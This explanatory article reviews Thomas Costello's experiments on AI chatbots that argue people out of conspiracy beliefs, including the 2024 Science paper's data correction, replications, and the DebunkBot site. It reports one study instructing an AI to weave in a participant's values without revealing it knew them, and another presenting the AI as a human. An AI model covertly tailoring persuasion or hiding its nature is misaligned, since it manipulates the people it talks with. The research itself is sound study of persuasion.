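# Thomas Costello's research on AI dialogues and conspiracy beliefs

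## The 2024 experiment and its correction

Thomas Costello is a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies where people's political and social beliefs come from and what changes them. He is best known for *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in *Science* in September 2024. In that experiment, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it for a few minutes with an AI instructed to argue them out of it. A conspiracy theory here is an explanation of events as the secret, malevolent plot of powerful people. The research concerns poorly supported theories, such as the claim that NASA staged the moon landings, though some conspiracy theories are true. The AI was a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not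 recovered two months later.

Costello earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Binghamton University in 2016 and a doctorate in psychology from Emory University in 2022, with training in clinical psychology, according to American University's *Thomas Costello*. He ran the experiment as a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was teaching at American University in Washington by the time it was published. He now works in Carnegie Mellon's Department of Social and Decision Sciences and has built DebunkBot, a public version of the chatbot, according to the university's *Thomas Costello*. His co-authors were Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist at Cornell, and David Rand, a cognitive scientist at MIT. Costello already knew the field's usual explanations well, having co-written a 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) on the motives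 and personality traits associated with conspiracy belief.

### Why facts were supposed to fail

Those explanations gave little reason to expect success. On the needs-based account, people take up conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy a wish for control over their surroundings, for certainty, for security, or for the feeling of being unique. Giving up the belief would leave that need unmet again, so the believer has a reason to keep it that is unrelated to the evidence.

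A related idea, motivated reasoning, is that people weigh evidence in ways that protect beliefs they want to keep. For instance, they may ignore a document that contradicts the belief, or judge it more strictly than documents that support it. Some believers have more to protect because their identity or friendships are tied to the theory. If all this is right, giving believers facts is nearly pointless until the underlying need or identity changes.

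Costello and colleagues proposed a more mundane explanation, that debunking had a poor record because the corrections had been bad. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it mistaken or misread, and can outlast a sceptic who knows only the general case. People also believe the same theory for different reasons. One participant who thought the moon landings were fake argued that the Van Allen radiation belts would have killed the astronauts. Other believers point to the flag's movement or the missing stars in the photographs, and a correction about the flag doesn't answer the argument about radiation. An LLM can draw on a vast amount of text about almost any theory and reply to the particular evidence a person brings, so it offered a way to make corrections both detailed and tailored to each person.

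Earlier studies could not show whether believers were immovable or the corrections were weak, because either would produce small effects. The paper cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations across 273 estimates of earlier attempts. Much of that work tried to prevent belief, or tested arguments on randomly chosen survey-takers who may never have held the theory. The new experiment gave believers better evidence without addressing their psychological needs, so if those needs sustain the belief, the evidence should change it very little.

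### What the participants did

The authors recruited Americans through CloudResearch Connect, an online panel whose members take surveys for pay, and set quotas for age, gender, race and ethnicity. Study 1 ran in January 2024. Study 2 ran in two waves, in late February and early March.

Participants in Study 1 first rated fifteen well-known conspiracy theories from a standard questionnaire. After a distractor task, they described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found credible and why, and then the specific evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, summarized the belief in one sentence, as a plain assertion that didn't hint it was a conspiracy theory. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). This sentence is the participant's focal belief, and the main result is the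 change in its rating.

The analysis excluded people who described no genuine conspiracy theory (GPT-4 Turbo made that judgement too), people who rated their own theory below 50, and people who said that the summary misstated their view. Of the 1,055 who completed the opening measures in Study 1, 72.2% remained. These filters, where the paper's problems in 2026 began, rely on answers that people gave before the conversation. That is the right approach, because a filter based on later answers could remove people because of how they had reacted to the AI.

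The survey then randomly assigned 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue about the focal belief and 40% to a control dialogue. In the control dialogue, the AI chatted about the American medical system or firefighters, or debated the merits of cats and dogs. Both kinds of dialogue had three rounds, and the conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. Comparing the two groups controls for anything other than the argument that might shift a rating, such as second thoughts on rereading the same sentence or the novelty of talking to a machine.

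For the debunking dialogue, the researchers instructed the model to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing in" the theory, using simple language and working from the participant's own reasoning. They also gave it the participant's rating and used the participant's explanation as the opening message, so that the first reply could go straight to the evidence. The model could not search the web. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, so participants had a lot to read in eight minutes.

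The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI, even though earlier studies had mostly found people less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from an AI.

After the conversation, everyone rated the focal belief again. Study 2 followed nearly the same procedure but left out the fifteen-item questionnaire, in case it had prompted people to name theories they would not otherwise have thought of. The researchers also disabled pasting, to make it harder for participants to have a chatbot write their answers, and asked participants how important the theory was to their understanding of the world.

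### The results as published in 2024

In Study 1, the debunking dialogue lowered the focal belief by 16.8 points more than the control dialogue did (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of individual scores, was 1.15. By convention, 0.8 is already large. But admitting only people at 50 or above narrows the spread, which raises d for any given difference in points, so the difference in points is safer to quote. In Study 2, the difference was 12.3 points and d was 0.79.

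Belief among treated participants fell by 21.4% in Study 1 and 19.4% in Study 2, compared with 1.0% and 2.9% in the control groups. The widely quoted "20%" comes from these results and describes how far belief fell, rather than how many people gave up their theory. Someone who started at 80 and fell by 21% would end near 63, still on the believing side of the midpoint. In Study 1, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The rest of the treated group, nearly three-quarters, still leaned towards their theory or ended exactly at the midpoint.

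The authors ran two further checks. The first used 303 people in Study 1 whose focal belief closely matched one of the fifteen questionnaire items, which they had rated before describing any theory of their own. The effect on those ratings was 12.0 points, somewhat smaller than the headline result but still clear. Later experiments test whether the way of measuring belief inflated the result. The second check used a less attentive pool of respondents from another supplier, Lucid, and belief fell by 11 points. The authors present this as a replication, but it is weak evidence because only 101 people entered the analysis and there was no control group.

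The authors contacted Study 1 participants again ten days and two months after the study. Average belief in the treatment group had changed by less than a point since the conversation. About a third of the sample had dropped out by the second follow-up, at nearly the same rate in both groups, and the treated participants who stayed had started out no less convinced than those who left. In a stricter test, the authors assumed that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, and the effect was still 12.7 points. This test used a dropout rate of 14%, which is close to the rate at ten days but far below the rate at two months, so it is less reassuring about the longer interval. Study 2 had no follow-up, so the paper's evidence for durability comes from Study 1 alone.

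The more a theory mattered to people, the less the argument shifted them, as the needs-based account predicts. Among those who gave their theory the highest rating for importance, the effect was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Their beliefs did move on average, if only just, which is evidence against the view that facts cannot change such beliefs. A general tendency to believe conspiracy theories was less of an obstacle. People in the top tenth on the fifteen-item questionnaire, who endorsed virtually everything on it, showed an effect of 9.1 points.

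The effect depended little on the subject of the theory. The authors sorted the theories into twelve common kinds, and the dialogue significantly lowered belief in all but one. It lowered belief by 10.6 points even for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, a current partisan issue.

There was also some spillover to beliefs that the conversation did not discuss. Treated participants' average rating of the other theories on the questionnaire fell by 3.1 points, while the control group's rose by 1.6. For theories that participants had believed at the outset, ratings fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. Some fall in the control group was to be expected, because people's highest ratings tend to drop a little when they are asked again. Two months later, a gap of 5.3 points between the groups remained on those theories.

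Study 2 also measured what participants intended to do. Treated participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Both shifts were about 0.4 standard deviations. Willingness to join a protest in support of the theory was low to begin with and did not change detectably. The researchers had also planned to measure behaviour by asking each participant to sign a petition against their own theory, written by GPT-4 Turbo. But when crowd workers read 404 of the petitions, they judged that only 199 opposed the theory. One, written for a believer in hidden aliens, called for more government transparency about aliens. The researchers discarded the measure, so the trial provides no evidence of what people do after such a conversation.

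To check whether the AI was persuading people with false claims, Costello and his coauthors hired a professional fact-checker, who assessed 128 claims from sample conversations across eleven major topics. The checker rated 127 of them true (99.2%), one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative slant. The prompt for the debunking dialogue contained no instruction to be truthful, so this accuracy came from the model's defaults. The sample was small, however. If 2% of all the model's claims had been false, a random sample of 128 would still have contained no false claims about one time in thirteen.

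A few participants, 1.2%, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, which is too wide for the estimate to be informative. The better evidence is the contrast with the least plausible theories, where the dialogue lowered belief by 16.3 points.

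Costello and colleagues concluded that many believers will revise their views when they meet good enough evidence. They wrote that the results call into question theories that needs and motives are the main drivers of conspiracy belief, though they did not rule out some role for needs. They based this interpretation partly on what the AI wrote. When they had GPT-4 Turbo classify the transcripts, it marked alternative explanations based on evidence as a heavily used tactic in 83% of conversations, and appeals to emotion or psychological needs as much rarer. They warned that they had not checked these classifications against human raters. The counts also do not establish which tactics changed people's minds.

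The participants were paid survey-takers, and the authors concede that people active in conspiracy groups might respond differently. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, John Kerr, a public health researcher at the University of Otago, pointed to a study that followed Australians and New Zealanders for seven months and found that some of them moved in and out of conspiracy beliefs. If many believers hold their theories that loosely, a sizeable average effect is weaker evidence against the needs-based account, which was always mainly about committed believers.

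### The prize, the expression of concern and the corrected data

According to Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello said the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, which prompted them to re-check all the data. In February 2026 the paper reporting the experiment won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the publisher of *Science*, awards to its outstanding paper of the year.

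By the middle of June the same paper carried an expression of concern, which is a journal's notice that a published paper has problems under review, not a retraction. The text that Phelan released in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two problems. The published analysis code inconsistently applied the screening criteria stated in the manuscript, and a merging error had left extraneous, spliced-together rows in the public dataset. Anyone who tried to reproduce the paper's exact numbers from that dataset would have struggled. Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 June, covered the notice as a false alarm, even though the problems were real.

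Some of the errors are visible in the accepted manuscript. It reports 774 analysed participants in Study 1 and 1,553 in Study 2, a total of 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190. The men, women and others in Study 2 add up to 1,407. In Study 1, subtracting the listed exclusions from the 1,190 people who began leaves 753, not 774. These bookkeeping errors don't suggest that the effect was imaginary, but a careful reader could have caught them in 2024.

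After learning of the inconsistencies, the authors reported them to *Science* themselves and supplied a corrected analysis. They said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. "None of the findings or conclusions will change as a result of this process," Costello told Retraction Watch for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. He declined to go into detail during the review. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who had reproduced the result with his students in two experiments of their own, thought the episode showed that journals should re-run authors' code on authors' data before accepting a paper.

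On 29 September 2026 the authors posted corrected data in *Data from*, the archive by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) that accompanies the article.

| | As published in 2024 | Corrected data, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 participants after screening | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2 participants after screening | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Total in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Average fall in focal belief | about 20% | about 20% |
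| Effect still present at two months | yes | yes |
| Study 1, points more than control | 16.8 | not on the archive page |
| Study 2, points more than control | 12.3 | not on the archive page |

The new screened samples total 2,094 people, 2,044 of whom gave ratings both before and after the conversation. The archive page does not give corrected values for the 16.8 and 12.3 points. The authors posted their summary table of corrections and the code in a separate package on Zenodo, a research repository.

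The correction lowered the number of participants given in the abstract by 146, or one in fifteen. Suppose it had only removed one treated participant in fifteen, and that belief among those removed had fallen by 40%, twice the average. The average fall among the rest would still be 18.6%. The actual correction was more complicated than a simple removal, but errors on this scale would have to be very lopsided to account for an effect of this size.

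The finer-grained results are less secure. The confidence interval for people who rated their theory most important began at 0.3 points, so a modest change in who counts as a participant could make it include zero. This result bears most directly on the needs-based account. The authors also specify that the corrected headline figures use ordinary standard errors, as the original code did, although the manuscript describes robust ones. The choice could matter for a 6-point effect, though it matters little for a 17-point one.

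The authors describe the September tables as final and have prepared corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials. Neither the archive page nor the June notice records a decision by Science, and it is unconfirmed whether the journal has published the correction or closed the expression of concern.

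## Repeat experiments and the public DebunkBot site

The 2024 experiment used one company's model and let participants choose any conspiracy theory. Costello's team has since tried the debunking dialogue on three kinds of belief that looked harder to change. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) covers theories about two shootings while the facts were still emerging. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues), a report on the Anti-Defamation League's website, covers theories about Jews. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested the dialogue on Republicans who believed that fraud had tainted the 2020 presidential election. All the participants were American adults from online survey panels.

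| Subject | Believers | Model | Compared with | Extra fall in focal belief, in points | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Donald Trump, July 2024 | 472 of 789 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | unrelated chat; fact sheet | 7.0; 5.6 | two months, other beliefs only |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk, September 2025 | 1,042 of 1,982 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | unrelated chat; fact sheet | 7.5; 6.5 | one month, other beliefs only |
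| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | unrelated chat; warning notice | 13.1; 9.3 | about five weeks |
| Election denial, first study | 1,170 | GPT-4 Turbo | AI that disagreed without giving evidence | 4.1 | none reported |
| Election denial, second study | 598 | GPT-4 Turbo | unrelated chat; AI that disagreed without giving evidence | 4.4; 4.6 | none reported |

### Theories about events still unfolding

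New conspiracy theories can do damage quickly. In 2020 the claim that 5G masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks on telecoms equipment, as Uko recalls in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026). But a chatbot that persuades with evidence should struggle when there is hardly any. The Trump study began three days after the shooting, when investigators knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Slightly more was known when the Kirk study ran, about a week after the activist's death.

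Neither Gemini model had the event in its training data, so the researchers added a digest of news reports to the instructions that separated confirmed facts, debunked rumours and open questions. In the Kirk study the model could also search the web to check facts, but in 34 conversations it still wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered.

The dialogue reduced belief more than either a fact sheet or a debate with the AI about cats and dogs. The fact sheet, which a quarter of the participants read, gave fifteen sourced points about the event but lowered belief only about one point more than the cats and dogs debate did. The dialogue's advantage may come from answering each person's own claims rather than from the back-and-forth. *Just the Facts* (2026), the team's study of what makes the dialogues effective, found that a single tailored message also worked.

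An effect of 7 points is roughly half of what the team reported in 2024. One possible reason is thin evidence. Another is that the new studies let in people with weaker beliefs, whose scores had less room to fall. These studies dropped the 2024 cut-off at 50 and kept people whose written answers an AI had classed as "maybe" conspiratorial. The average starting belief in the Trump study was 48.5.

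More people quit the debunking dialogue than the alternatives. In the Trump study, 32 people left it before the end, compared with three who left the unrelated chat and none who left the fact sheet. The researchers counted dropouts' beliefs as unchanged. Under a harsher assumption about who had left, the Trump study no longer showed that the dialogue beat the fact sheet. The Kirk study, which was larger and had a pre-registered analysis (one committed to in advance), still did.

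The follow-ups asked about later events rather than the original theories, so they can't show whether the drop in belief lasted. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a second gunman was charged with trying to kill him. Among 270 returning believers, those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk study, the team pre-registered a similar test using an attack on a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, and found no effect among 872 returning believers. Those who had been through the dialogue scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy belief, but the difference lost significance once the team adjusted for who had come back. Costello and colleagues call the evidence of carry-over to later events suggestive, and the failure of the pre-registered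 test makes a stronger claim hard to justify.

### Antisemitic theories and election denial

Antisemitic theories are centuries old and linked to prejudice, so on the usual accounts facts should do little to weaken belief in them. Of the 2,432 people who completed the opening survey and passed its attention check, about half rated at least one of six antisemitic statements above the midpoint. One statement was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. These people went on to the experiment, where one group had an unrelated chat and then read a notice that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The notice offered no evidence.

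The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat alone, which is within the range of the two original studies as published in 2024. About five weeks later, 896 participants returned. Average belief in the debunking group, which had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment, was now 70.3. Belief in the control group had meanwhile fallen, which narrowed the gap, and Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect remained.

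They also asked participants how favourably they viewed Jews, from 0 to 100. The dialogue made no detectable difference across the whole sample, but among the 266 people who started below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. They conclude that correcting false beliefs can reduce the prejudice attached to them. They estimate that about half of the gain in favourability also lasted until follow-up, but a direct comparison of the groups at that point no longer found a significant difference in attitudes, so its durability is uncertain. Belief fell less among the participants who were most antisemitic at the start.

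Election denial changed least. The election paper's abstract gives the sample as 1,802 Republicans and its supplement gives 1,768, all from the less attentive Lucid pool. In the first study, one group talked to an AI that based its arguments on the participant's own claims. Another group talked to an AI that also had a summary of the participant's values, which the researchers told it to work into its arguments without revealing that it knew them. A comparison group talked to an AI that disagreed with them but had instructions not to argue from evidence or reason.

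Tailoring the dialogue to participants' values had no clear benefit. The information-tailored dialogue lowered participants' confidence in their own claims by 4.1 points more than bare disagreement did. For the values-tailored dialogue, the difference was 2.2 points, which could be chance, as could the difference between the two dialogues. According to the abstract, both versions outperformed both a control dialogue and simple disagreement, but the direct comparisons in the supplement from Hopkins and colleagues support this only for the information-tailored version. In a model that combines the two studies, the values-tailored version lowered confidence by about 4 points more than unrelated chat did, but those two groups were never in the same study.

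The abstract also reports that the strongest deniers changed their views most, but the supplement is again less clear. In the first study, they did lose more confidence than others in the claims they had written themselves. But the stronger people's initial denial, the less the information-tailored dialogue changed their belief about whether fraud had altered the result. Neither study detectably changed whether people expected a fair count in 2024, arguably the belief that mattered most in practice at the time.

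The 2024 trial found a larger drop in belief for theories about the same election, but the later studies recruited only Republicans, took place in the run-up to the next presidential election, and asked everyone about this one subject. A smaller effect is unsurprising under those conditions, and it is probably a better guide to how a short conversation affects a current partisan grievance.

### Tests by other researchers

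All of these trials share authors with the 2024 paper. The best outside test is *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues at Radboud University and the University of Erfurt. They suspected that the original result depended partly on which conspiracy theories people discussed. The most common choice in 2024 was the Kennedy assassination, which has little bearing on most people's lives. Theories about health made up only about 8% of the sample.

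The researchers recruited British and American adults with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, of whom 554 remained after screening. Participants had three rounds of conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, either about their theory or, in the control group, about their experiences with the fire service. The dialogue lowered belief by 7.9 points more than the control conversation (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 10.4; effect size 0.63). About 12% of the treated group ended below the midpoint, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. The study had no follow-up. It is good independent evidence that the effect is real, though it was much smaller than in 2024.

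Another group in the same experiment believed they were talking to a person, such as a journalist in training. Their belief fell by 13.8 points more than the control group's. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), by the original team, had found no such difference when the AI was presented as human. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have since grown warier of chatbots, especially about health. Another possible explanation is that the researchers removed 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, and those who stayed may have been more trusting. That problem doesn't affect the 7.9-point result, which comes from people who knew they were talking to an AI.

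Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students at Dartmouth reproduced the result in two experiments, which would make them a second outside team to repeat the work. Neither experiment appears among the publications on his CV, so there is no published sample or effect size to support his report.

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a small outside study done as a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, found almost no effect. Fifteen adults discussed election fraud with ChatGPT over three rounds, while ten others had a comparison conversation. Most participants finished with the views they had started with. The study is far too small to support Conway's interpretation that brief rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs rooted in mistrust or partisan identity. If individual changes varied as much as they did among the vaccine sceptics, the margin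 of error would be about ten points either way, enough to hide every effect in the election studies and the 7.9-point effect.

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that used a method called street epistemology, asking people for their reasons and then for their doubts instead of offering facts. Belief fell, but it fell about as much when people wrote down their reasons or reservations without AI. Ordinary beliefs, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism, also weakened. Every group did some form of reflection, so part of the drop may have come from asking the same question twice. Belief did not change among the people most inclined to see conspiracies.

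### What happens on the public site

The team opened DebunkBot to the public when the *Science* paper came out, expecting press coverage to bring visitors. Visitors follow much the same steps as the 2024 participants. They describe a theory, rate how strongly they believe it, argue with the chatbot over three replies, and then rate their belief again.

Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from the public DebunkBot site with Costello's permission. More than 30,000 people had visited the site in about four months, but the great majority never finished a conversation. Of the visitors in the analysis, 61% were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% were unchanged and 17% were more certain (the figures are rounded). The most common result, for 9% of these visitors, was a certainty rating of 100 both before and after the conversation.

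The site's visitors were far from representative of the US population. Some 68% identified with or leaned towards the Democrats and 11.5% towards the Republicans, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third asked the researchers not to use their data. Dollman points out that people suspicious enough to opt out are the ones researchers would most like to study.

The 61% can't be read as a success rate because everyone who used the site got the treatment, so we can't tell how the ratings would have changed without it. Some visitors enter a theory for fun, rate their belief in it at 90, and then give an honest rating of 20 at the end. Others come because they already have doubts. People who find the chatbot annoying may also leave before the second rating, so those who remain may be more receptive to it. The site has no randomly assigned control group, which would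 have included similar jokers and doubters for comparison. The 61% could also understate the chatbot's effect, because 6% of visitors began and ended at 0 and their ratings had no room to fall.

Dollman also tried the site and found the replies long and rather general. Dollman got the best answer only after asking directly for the most damaging piece of evidence. In a separate section for people who disagree with experts, Dollman entered a fairly plausible claim about ketogenic diets and rated it at 55. The AI argued as though the claim were ludicrous and Dollman were sure of it.

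The site now runs on Gemini, and teachers have told Costello that they use it in lessons on critical thinking, according to Bittel. The rebuilt site has information about its makers but no visitor numbers, so the January 2025 count is still the most informative.

### Reach, obliging answers and behaviour

The profile of those visitors supports the most practical objection to this research, that committed believers may never open such a tool. A believer who distrusts institutions has little reason to consult something called DebunkBot and may think it is part of the conspiracy. The trials avoid this problem by paying people to take part. Ballot and colleagues also recruited only people who had used chatbots before. Costello's team accepts the objection. Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge and propose building such chatbots into search engines and social media, advertising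 them, or having people whom believers trust recommend them. Dollman reports that Costello has also suggested an "EagleChat" version of the site for a different audience. None of the trials above tested these ideas, so it is still unknown how many believers would talk to the chatbot without being paid.

A second objection is that paid participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. In the antisemitism trial, Costello and colleagues tested this with a warning notice that made the purpose obvious but offered no evidence. Belief fell by about 4 points more in that group than after unrelated chat alone, and by about 13 points more after the dialogue. By this measure, a wish to please could account for at most about a third of the effect, and some of the 4 points may be real persuasion. The test is imperfect because people may feel more pressure to concede after a long argument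 than after a short notice. But the researchers also cite two earlier studies that found little sign of such compliance in anonymous online surveys, and they think it implausible that participants would still be giving answers to please them a month or two later. The lasting drop in antisemitic belief fits that argument, but the follow-up results for the two shootings were mixed and support it much less.

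The third objection has no good answer yet. Every result above is self-reported, and as Meyer and colleagues note, agreeing with a theory in a survey doesn't mean that someone is invested in it or will act on it. The 2024 team had to discard its one attempt to measure behaviour. The later trials asked about intentions and attitudes that might lead to action, but found little change. The Kirk dialogue did not change support for political violence, which was already so low that it could hardly fall, and the second election study found no change in how likely people said they were to vote. We don't know whether anyone got a vaccine, left a group or stopped sharing a theory because of one of these conversations.

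## Experiments on why the dialogues work

A debunking dialogue gives a believer facts, a patient listener, a machine that may seem impartial, and a request to spell out the belief. Any of these might lower the believer's confidence rating. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate their effects in *Just the Facts* (current version November 2026).

The experiments test four explanations for why belief falls after the dialogues. The first is that the AI presents good counterevidence that answers the person's own reasons. The second is that people may defer to a machine they think is neutral or unusually well informed. The third is that the conversational format may make people less defensive or wear them down. The fourth is that the fall is partly an artefact of how the researchers measured belief. In the 2024 procedure, participants wrote out their evidence just before the first rating,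 which could itself have shifted that rating. The sentence they rated also often included some of that evidence, so someone could concede a detail about the flag on the Moon and give a lower rating while still thinking NASA faked the landings.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The researchers repeated the original dialogue and compared it with versions that each changed one feature. If belief falls much less without a feature, that feature contributed to the effect. If belief falls just as much, the feature isn't necessary, though it may still help a little.

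Study 1 used GPT-4 and assigned 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to eight conditions. Study 2 used GPT-5.2 and assigned 903 people to the full dialogue, a single tailored message with no chance to reply, or a chat about an unrelated topic. Average belief at the start was about 81 in both studies.

| Condition | What changed | Fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
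| **Study 1** | | |
| Full dialogue | nothing; repeats the 2024 treatment | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Inform only | AI told to explain the evidence, not to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Short replies | AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Aim disclosed | participants told that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Debate | participants told that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
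| Evidence left out of rated sentence | sentence gives only the broad claim | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Belief rated first | rating comes before participants describe their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No facts | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| **Study 2** | | |
| Full dialogue | nothing | 14.6 (12.5 to 16.7) |
| Single message | one tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 (9.7 to 13.8) |
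| Control | chat about an unrelated topic | 1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |

The Study 2 figures adjust for starting belief, and the Study 1 figures do not.

Only the no-facts instruction clearly weakened the dialogue. Belief fell by about 7 points less under that instruction, with an interval from 2.8 to 11.4. GPT-4 was still told to persuade and to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but it could not use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any appeal to reason. An earlier version of *Just the Facts* said the no-facts conversation had a null effect, which was slightly too strong. Study 1 had no untreated group, but ratings fell by about 1.4 points in Study 2's control group. If the same drift occurred in Study 1, the no-facts conversation lowered belief by about 2.4 points and the full dialogue by 9.5.

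The other Study 1 comparisons are less precise than the table might suggest. Each could reliably detect only losses of about 6 or 7 points or more, over half of the full effect. For the version that disclosed the AI's aim, the data are compatible with a loss of slightly over half the effect. On average, however, the six variants lowered belief by 0.6 points more than the full dialogue, with an interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. It's unlikely that any of these features is essential, but some could easily contribute 2 or 3 points.

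Conversation probably helps somewhat. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). But 5.1% of people dropped out of the full dialogue, compared with 0.8% of those who got the message. In an analysis that counted dropouts as unmoved, the dialogue beat the control by 12.5 points and the message beat it by 10.3. The message may therefore be nearly as good for someone who wants to reach a lot of people.

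The drop in belief does not seem to be an artifact of how it was measured. Belief fell at least as much when the statement participants rated left out their evidence, so they were not merely conceding details. Asking for the first rating before asking for evidence made no detectable difference.

### What the AI wrote and what participants noticed

The no-facts prompt removed most of the AI's factual claims, but it also changed how the AI argued. The conversations contained an average of 0.7 specific, checkable claims, compared with about 13 in the other Study 1 conditions. Credible sources appeared in 2% of the AI's opening messages, compared with 80% in the full dialogue. GPT-4 turned instead to stories, analogies and feelings, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. One participant complained that it "didn't really address my questions". The experiment therefore compares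 a well-argued conversation with a rather evasive one. The authors acknowledge that it can't separate the contribution of facts from that of logic, citations or simply answering the point.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to rate the AI's opening messages on sixteen strategies, which they grouped into five. Belief fell by an extra 4.9 points for each standard deviation increase in rebuttal with evidence and reasoning, and by an extra 3.2 points for each standard deviation increase in citing sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no clear relationship with belief change.

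This is much weaker evidence than the experiment itself. The AI may write better rebuttals of theories that are easy to refute, and believers in those theories may be easier to persuade anyway. The coding is also somewhat circular, since GPT-4o rated text by GPT-4 on a list of strategies that GPT-4 Turbo had suggested. In the statistical model, the strategies missing from the no-facts condition account for a loss of 16 points, but the total loss in that analysis was only 8. The evidence on rapport is better, because the inform-only prompt was randomly assigned and sharply reduced rapport, yet belief fell just as much.

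The ratings also raise doubts about the paper's title. Within the full dialogue, opening messages that scored higher on rebuttal contained *fewer* specific factual claims (a correlation of −0.30). In a separate analysis of 1,963 conversations from both studies, the share of specific facts did not predict belief change. However, belief change was 1.5 points larger for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of claims about what would follow if the theory were true, such as the claim that faking the Moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for fifty years. This evidence is tentative because the relationship was weaker when the analysis used the number of such claims instead of their share, but it suggests that facts persuade when they form part of an argument.

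Participants' own explanations are consistent with the view that the dialogues work because of their content. Those whose belief fell mostly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their theory, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. However, people are not always good judges of what changed their mind, and it is more flattering to credit the evidence than the AI's niceness.

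### Who changed most

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. In pooled data from Study 2 and the two 2024 experiments (2,594 people), the dialogue lowered belief by 17.4 points among people one standard deviation above average in trust, and still lowered it by 10.7 points among those one standard deviation below.

Open-mindedness made a similar difference. In data from the first 2024 experiment, the effect was about 12 points among people less inclined to revise their beliefs in response to evidence, and about 20 among those more inclined. The researchers measured this trait twelve days after the dialogue, so some people may have described themselves as open-minded because they had just changed their mind. Average open-mindedness scores were nearly the same in the treatment and control groups, which makes this explanation less likely.

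Prior exposure to counterarguments made almost no difference. The effect was 13.8 points for people with relatively little exposure and 12.4 points for those with a lot.

### Does the AI label help?

Boissin and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on who participants think they are talking to. They told some participants it was an AI and others it was an expert, though GPT-4o wrote every reply. Neither the label nor a more human tone made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, compared with 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience. This fits poorly with the idea that conspiracy theories are unusually resistant to evidence.

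The deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45% of participants clearly referred to their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Dropout was high, at 47.5% in the expert group and 42.7% in the AI group. The null result held both when the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their beliefs and when they excluded people who had guessed that their partner was an AI.

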